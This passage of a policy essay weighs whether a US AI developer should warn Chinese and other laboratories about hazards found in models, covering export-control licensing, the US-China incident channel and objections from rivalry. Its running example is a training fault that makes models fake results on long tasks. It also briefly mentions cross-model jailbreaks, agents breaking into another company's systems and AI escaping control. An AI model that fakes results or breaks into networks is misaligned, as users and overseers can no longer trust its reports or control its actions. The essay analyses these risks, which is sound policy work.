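| **Chinese laboratory not on the Entity List** | No licence | Usually no licence | Usually no licence, unless the use is restricted |
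| **Chinese laboratory on the Entity List** | No licence | Licence needed if the content is technology | Licence needed, and officials would probably refuse |
| **Hostile state's military laboratory** | No licence | Probably needs a licence | Officials would almost certainly refuse, and arms export rules may also forbid it |

Publishing first does little harm in the case of the training fault, but it would do much more for a jailbreak that worked on many models, including Zhipu's. It would be best to warn every affected developer privately and publish once they had defences. But if the details counted as technology, the developer would need a licence to warn Zhipu. An executive order gives the agencies 90 days to decide on an application, more than six times the maximum embargo on the linux-distros list, and they would probably refuse. The developer would then have to either publish the jailbreak,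 which would give it to attackers, or leave Zhipu's users exposed.

The law also allows some things that the developer should not do, such as publishing the whole fix where the military laboratory could read it.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

A government can pass on a warning that a company is not allowed to send itself. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic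 Complexities*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent and He kept chip export controls out of the talks. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

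The two governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
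| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese announcement did not.

The US and China also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China wanted to continue the talks but saw the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI (quoted in Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

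Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow AI development and said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

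It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

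The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

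### Thresholds, staffing and companies

Neither government has publicly said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear what each side would tell the other. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might qualify. The training fault in the invented example probably would not, because it has not harmed anyone yet and the US government would be warning China about Chinese models as well as American ones.

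EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also leave open who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. It relays a warning from Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, an early message explaining what had happened could matter a great deal, but only if the recipient had the authority to pass it on and enough technical knowledge to judge it.

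Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have not always worked. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The September agreement includes the AI channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

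Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the AI channel was easily achievable but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, because the governments need to recognise shared vulnerabilities but don't need to trust each other first. He thought named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis.

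The failures in 1999 and 2023 are a stronger objection to relying on the channel in a confrontation than to using it for routine warnings. During a confrontation, a government may refuse to answer to show anger. A warning about a training fault is less likely to hurt a government's pride, and the recipient can read it without replying. Using the channel regularly for minor hazards would also test the contacts before anyone needed them urgently.

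Harjani noted that the proposal left out private companies, which build the models and usually learn of faults first. A warning might have to pass from the US developer to the US government, then to the Chinese government, then to the Chinese laboratory. If each handover independently had an 80% chance of success, the warning would reach the laboratory only 51% of the time. Each handover would also take time, as Google's internal delay during the Meltdown disclosure showed.

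### What a company still owes after telling its government

Telling the US government is still useful. It isn't an export, so the developer can include the working fix and the evidence behind the warning. Officials can then grant a licence or send the warning themselves.

This matters most for the jailbreak, because if the developer is not allowed to warn Zhipu privately, the government channel may be the only way to warn it before publication. The warning would reach the Chinese state first, so the US government should describe only the weakness and name the feature to switch off.

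A report to Washington doesn't fulfill the developer's duty if officials do nothing with it. They may consider the hazard too minor for a presidential agreement, or withhold the report as a bargaining chip in trade talks. Reporting to Washington also doesn't help the European laboratory, and officials cannot answer detailed questions about the fault without the developer's help.

In the invented example, the developer could tell the US government on a Monday that it will publish the warning that Friday, and ask whether officials object. If officials gave a specific reason to wait, such as an attack they were trying to stop, a short delay would be reasonable. If they did not reply, the developer should publish the warning on Friday and send the same text to the startup and both open-weight laboratories. It should keep the working fix out of the notice and decide separately who may have it.

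## Does rivalry with an authoritarian state outweigh the case for warning its laboratories?

A US developer that is legally allowed to warn a Chinese laboratory might still believe it shouldn't. The laboratory operates under a government that represses dissidents and hacks foreign companies, and that government may benefit from whatever the laboratory learns. The concern extends to civilian laboratories, not only the military one in the invented example. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the Chinese army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A warning that improves a civilian laboratory's products may therefore also improve those the army uses.

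### Reliable models and repressive governments

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach, and powerful AI could remove that limit. An army could deploy a new ability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks. The leading countries would also shape the rules for the technology. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lead by 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

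A safeguard that makes Chinese models more dependable could work against that aim. Police who can trust a model's summaries of intercepted messages can watch more people with fewer officers.

The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. That is a fair answer to anyone who infers foreign aggression from domestic repression. But it does little to justify sharing a safeguard, because people in China would be the first victims of automated repression, and the duty not to contribute to harm covers them too.

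However, a faulty model doesn't reliably protect people from the police. If it produces false evidence, the police may arrest someone who did nothing. The fault helps the people under surveillance only if the police discover it and stop relying on the model. A warning could therefore slow automated repression for a while, but sharing a working fix could speed it up.

How much weight the objection deserves depends on the finding. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. This idea can be turned into a rough condition. Let *A* be the expected harm from accidents with a rival's models, and *D* the expected harm from their deliberate use. If a finding cuts accidental harm by a fraction *s* and raises deliberate harm by a fraction *g*, sharing it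 lowers the total only if

*sA* > *gD*, or *D*/*A* < *s*/*g*.

The table assumes that deliberate harm rises in proportion to capability. The first row uses Sheehan's figures, and the other two are invented for comparison:

| Finding | Cut in accidental harm | Rise in deliberate harm | Sharing lowers total harm if deliberate harm is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sheehan's technique** | 25% | 2% | 12.5 times accidental harm |
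| **Hazard warning** | 10% | 0.5% | 20 times accidental harm |
| **Fix that makes models much more useful** | 25% | 20% | 1.25 times accidental harm |

A military laboratory builds models to use against opponents, so its models probably cause much more deliberate harm relative to accidental harm than those of a company that sells to clinics. Deliberate harm also may not rise in proportion to reliability. A small gain in reliability might be just enough for an army to trust a model with weapons, and deliberate harm would then rise sharply. Risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a system is safer, could also cancel part of the safety gain.

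### Amodei's case for leading and coordinating

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to stay ahead of China and also work with it on safety. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed slowing the development of more capable models in three steps, which would not have to happen in strict order. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democracies would coordinate with one another, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei concedes in the essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports.

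In the same essay, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". He expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he believes they could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

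Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough military and technological strength to deter aggression, but finds Amodei's claim about domination "more asserted than demonstrated". Drones require minerals, factories and trained units, none of which a better model supplies. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes the technology will obey the state.

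The contradiction is less serious than Bauschard suggests, because a government might control its models most of the time and still suffer a catastrophic failure. But it shows why a rival's lack of control can't simply count as an American advantage. If a Chinese system escaped, its government's hostility to the United States would no longer be the main danger.

Amodei's premises support sending a hazard warning. If American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, a warning that persuades a Chinese laboratory to pause gives the American companies more time to be careful. If Chinese projects run risks that American companies know how to avoid, warning those projects could make an accident less likely. Sharing a fix fits his argument less well, because it could let the Chinese laboratory continue without pausing.

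In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again opposed letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and called for coordination with China while keeping export controls. He also welcomed the planned channel for reporting incidents. The essay describes Anthropic's original hope that other companies would adopt the safety techniques it published. Chinese companies can read those publications too, so Anthropic's strategy already shares some safeguard methods with its rivals.

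Anthropic believes that safety talks with Chinese experts will be most productive if the United States has a large lead. That may be true of negotiations over rules, since the weaker side has more reason to compromise. But a developer that waited until 2028 to report a fault already present in Chinese models would leave users of those models exposed for two years. A large lead would also make warnings more valuable. If American developers encountered each new hazard 12 to 24 months before their Chinese competitors, a prompt warning could give those competitors time to change their training before they encountered it too.

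The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, their governance must extend beyond a democratic coalition. It proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy the authority to certify and, if necessary, restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would take years to create, but a company can send a warning now.

### Safety talks as a bargaining chip

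Another objection is that the Chinese government will use safety cooperation to obtain technology. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predict that Beijing will offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for access to American technology and data, break the resulting agreements, and then demand further concessions for complying in future.

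They cite several precedents:

- **Nuclear power:** A 2006 agreement put a reactor design from the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear programme. Over the next decade, organisations with ties to the Chinese government stole technical data from Westinghouse. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.
- **Sanctions:** China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea, but in 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries had to ask it to stop helping banned petroleum products reach the country.
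- **Climate:** China has made repeated pledges at climate summits while continuing to build large numbers of coal-fired power plants.
- **COVID-19:** China withheld critical information in the first stages of the pandemic.

The Westinghouse case is another reason to be careful about a joint project on the training fix, but it is less relevant to a one-page warning. The sanctions and climate cases involve broken promises, but a warning can protect people even if the recipient has promised nothing.

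The COVID-19 case supports a duty to warn. De la Bruyère and Picarsic believe the virus probably came from a Chinese laboratory, which remains disputed, but they criticise China's silence regardless of where the virus came from. That criticism makes sense only if a government should tell its rivals about a danger that could reach them. An American company that kept quiet about a serious fault in widely used models would be open to a similar complaint.

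Sending warnings unconditionally also gives Beijing less to bargain with. If Chinese negotiators know that American developers will report shared hazards anyway, they can't demand chips in exchange for listening. Sheehan similarly says that the US-China dialogue must not be used to trade safety measures for looser export controls, and that the Americans should walk away if this is all the Chinese officials want. In his view, a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession to another country will not carry them out well.

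Under Sheehan's alternative, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own systems, whatever the other did, because it considered this essential to its security. They would exchange limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. If discussing a particular test would reveal too much about how to build the ability it measures, they could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

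Such an exchange wouldn't require the two governments to trust each other's promises. Sheehan thinks experts can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, although understanding a risk doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. The exchange could also correct each side's assumption that the other has abandoned safety altogether, which might otherwise encourage both to cut corners.

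Some Americans do want to bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't agree to slow AI development if it would remain permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This conflicts with Sheehan's rule about the dialogue, but their proposal concerns a slowdown rather than hazard warnings. Slowing down is a continuing sacrifice, so each side has reason to demand something in return, whereas the recipient of a warning only has to check its own models.

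### The distillation accusations

De la Bruyère and Picarsic say that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". American developers have a specific complaint against several laboratories they might have to warn. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The models included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, first developed by xAI.

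*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies sent requests through several routes to get around restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, rejected the accusations as unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own work.

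Anthropic describes distillation as systematic industrial espionage that uses thousands of fraudulent accounts. The agencies said it violated the American companies' terms of use. Its legality is less settled, since Anthropic has asked Congress to clarify that such campaigns are illegal.

If the accusations are true, a laboratory that copied an American developer's model has a weak claim to that developer's help, and the developer could reasonably refuse to share a valuable safeguard method. The developer would also have a practical reason to refuse, because a company that evades access restrictions may not honour a confidentiality agreement.

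But the people who use the copied model have done nothing to lose their claim to a warning. If a company stole a drug formula and the inventor later discovered that the drug damaged the liver, the patients who had bought the copy would still need to know, and the inventor could warn them while suing the company. Likewise, an American developer can block accounts, go to court or ask for sanctions and still warn a clinic in Ohio that its model fakes results.

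Distillation may give the developer another reason to send the warning. If the American model fakes results on long tasks, the Chinese laboratory may have copied this fault along with the model's abilities. The American developer didn't consent to the copying, but it may be the only company that knows where the fault came from.

Withholding warnings is unlikely to be a good deterrent to future copying, because a laboratory can't tell which warnings it isn't receiving. To make a credible threat, the American developer would have to announce that it might keep quiet about dangers to the laboratory's customers. Keeping quiet would harm those customers first, and might hurt the laboratory only after an accident.

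Withholding warnings from all Chinese companies would also punish laboratories that the agencies had not accused. A rule based on conduct would apply equally to a company in a friendly country that copied American models, and a laboratory that stopped copying could regain access to safeguard methods.

### Would a Chinese laboratory believe an American competitor?

Many people in China think the United States treats AI as a contest that only one country can win. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises complaints from several Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while asking Washington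 to restrict China's chips and slow the country down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

An article from Fudan University likewise looks for commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's policy positions. Similar suspicion exists inside the laboratories. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. Liu regrets the "cruel arms race" but feels compelled to join it.

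These critics are right that Anthropic has a commercial interest in slower Chinese progress. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern about China and led to export controls. That account leaves out some of the reasons American officials had for worrying about the Chinese army. But a Chinese manager who agrees with it could easily interpret a warning that a training step is dangerous as an attempt to make a competitor stop.

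The Chinese laboratory could check the claim by running the sample tasks. The American developer could also say that it had changed its own training, and a laboratory in a third country could confirm the fault. Evidence from the Chinese laboratory's own models may be especially persuasive. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing is hostile to slowing down in large part because it fears containment. He thinks this hostility may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

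In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Washington can compete with Beijing and reassure it at the same time. They expect export controls to delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, because China has skilled researchers and will eventually obtain enough computing power. If Chinese leaders believe that American AI threatens their rule, they may neglect safety or even start a war. Brundage and Werner therefore want the United States to keep competing for the lead while making clear that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the Chinese government.

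They acknowledge that capabilities and safety are too closely linked for a rule to keep all of one secret and share all of the other. Their precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed over weapons and reactor exports but also signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes beyond warnings and recommends that the U.S. and Chinese governments share AI research.

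A company can warn a laboratory about a fault without promising anything about its own government's intentions. The warning therefore avoids a serious problem for diplomacy, where a critic could object that reassurance is dishonest if Americans really do hope to weaken the Communist Party, or useless if the party will not believe it.

Some former American officials support AI talks with China because of what Washington could learn. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the views of Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Chu values dialogue because it reveals where Chinese AI is going, what has succeeded and what has failed. Without it, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

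This is a selfish reason for an American nationalist to support contact, but it also gives Chinese laboratories a good reason to be guarded. If they suspect a safety question is meant to gather intelligence, they may not answer it, and may eventually ignore the warnings too. The developer should therefore write a warning that is useful even without a reply, and should ask only about the fault.

### Who learned about the cryptographic weaknesses first

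In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whom to tell about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. A joint statement from Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI on 5 December said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. It also said that they were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

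These are security flaws, not alignment findings. They concern the encryption that people use, and the models only helped to discover them.

The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government publicly urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards. The companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies have also restricted access to the research. They have not named the affected algorithms and do not intend to publish their methods.

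American officials knew before the rest of the world, but their public statement gave people in Beijing and Boston the same warning. The remedy was already public, though the method of attack and the names of the affected algorithms remained secret. Withholding the method is like withholding the working fix for a training fault, except that the method would help an attacker, not a builder.

The public warning was vague, which made it harder to use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three agencies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A hospital that can't afford to replace all its encryption at once doesn't know which systems to replace first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic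 say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, concludes that a cryptographic disaster does not seem imminent, though the companies still recommend moving faster.

Telling the government first made sense because it could coordinate the defence of many important systems. But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so a foreign government might fear that the agency would exploit the weaknesses before other countries had moved to the new standards. Nothing in the public statements suggests that the NSA has done so. Americans have the same concern about China's two-day reporting rule.

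The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI observed that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. If there were a 5% chance each month that someone else would find the same weaknesses, the cumulative chance would be 26% after six months and 46% after a year. Secrecy can give defenders time, but they have to prepare quickly.

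The training fault in the invented example gives the US developer much less reason to tell its government long before anyone else. An attacker who learned how to break encryption could read other people's messages, but one who learned that models fake results on long tasks could do little harm. Meanwhile, users would keep relying on false reports for as long as the fault stayed secret. Cryptographers had also prepared a remedy years in advance, whereas other AI developers can't start looking for one until they know about the fault.

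### Ranking the cases

Rivalry is a much stronger reason to withhold some findings than others:

| What the developer would share | Greater power for a repressive state | Bargaining for technology | Past wrongs by the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning of a shared accident risk** | Weak objection: it contains little that the state could use | Weak: the sender asks for nothing and offers no technology | Weak: the people at risk did not commit the wrong |
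| **Safeguard method for a civilian laboratory** | Moderate to strong: the army may buy the improved model | Moderate: the laboratory may want the engineering more than the safety | Moderate to strong: the laboratory may have lost its claim to help |
| **Hands-on help to a military laboratory** | Very strong: the army would use the result directly | Strong: joint work would reveal how the sender builds models | Strong: the sender could not check how the laboratory used its help |

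Rivalry affects the case for the warning least. Only unusual facts would justify silence, such as good evidence that the recipient would use the warning to attack other people's models before their owners could repair them. The Chinese government's record of repression does not justify silence by itself, because leaving the laboratory's users in danger would not reduce that repression.

The developer needs to decide separately whether to share each safeguard method. A technique for keeping weapons knowledge out of an open-weight model could protect Americans from terrorists while adding little to the Chinese army's power. The fix for faked results would make models more useful for almost any long task, including military planning. The developer therefore has a better reason to share the weapons-knowledge technique with a Chinese laboratory, even if both methods reduce the risk of an accident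 by the same amount.

Help to a military laboratory ranks last, and the US developer should not debug its models, supply its training code or send engineers to advise it. A fault that could cause an accidental nuclear launch would be a difficult exception, because it would endanger millions of people who had no part in the rivalry, and a general warning might not be enough to prevent the accident. The two governments should then decide what further help to exchange, because they can judge the military consequences and a company cannot.
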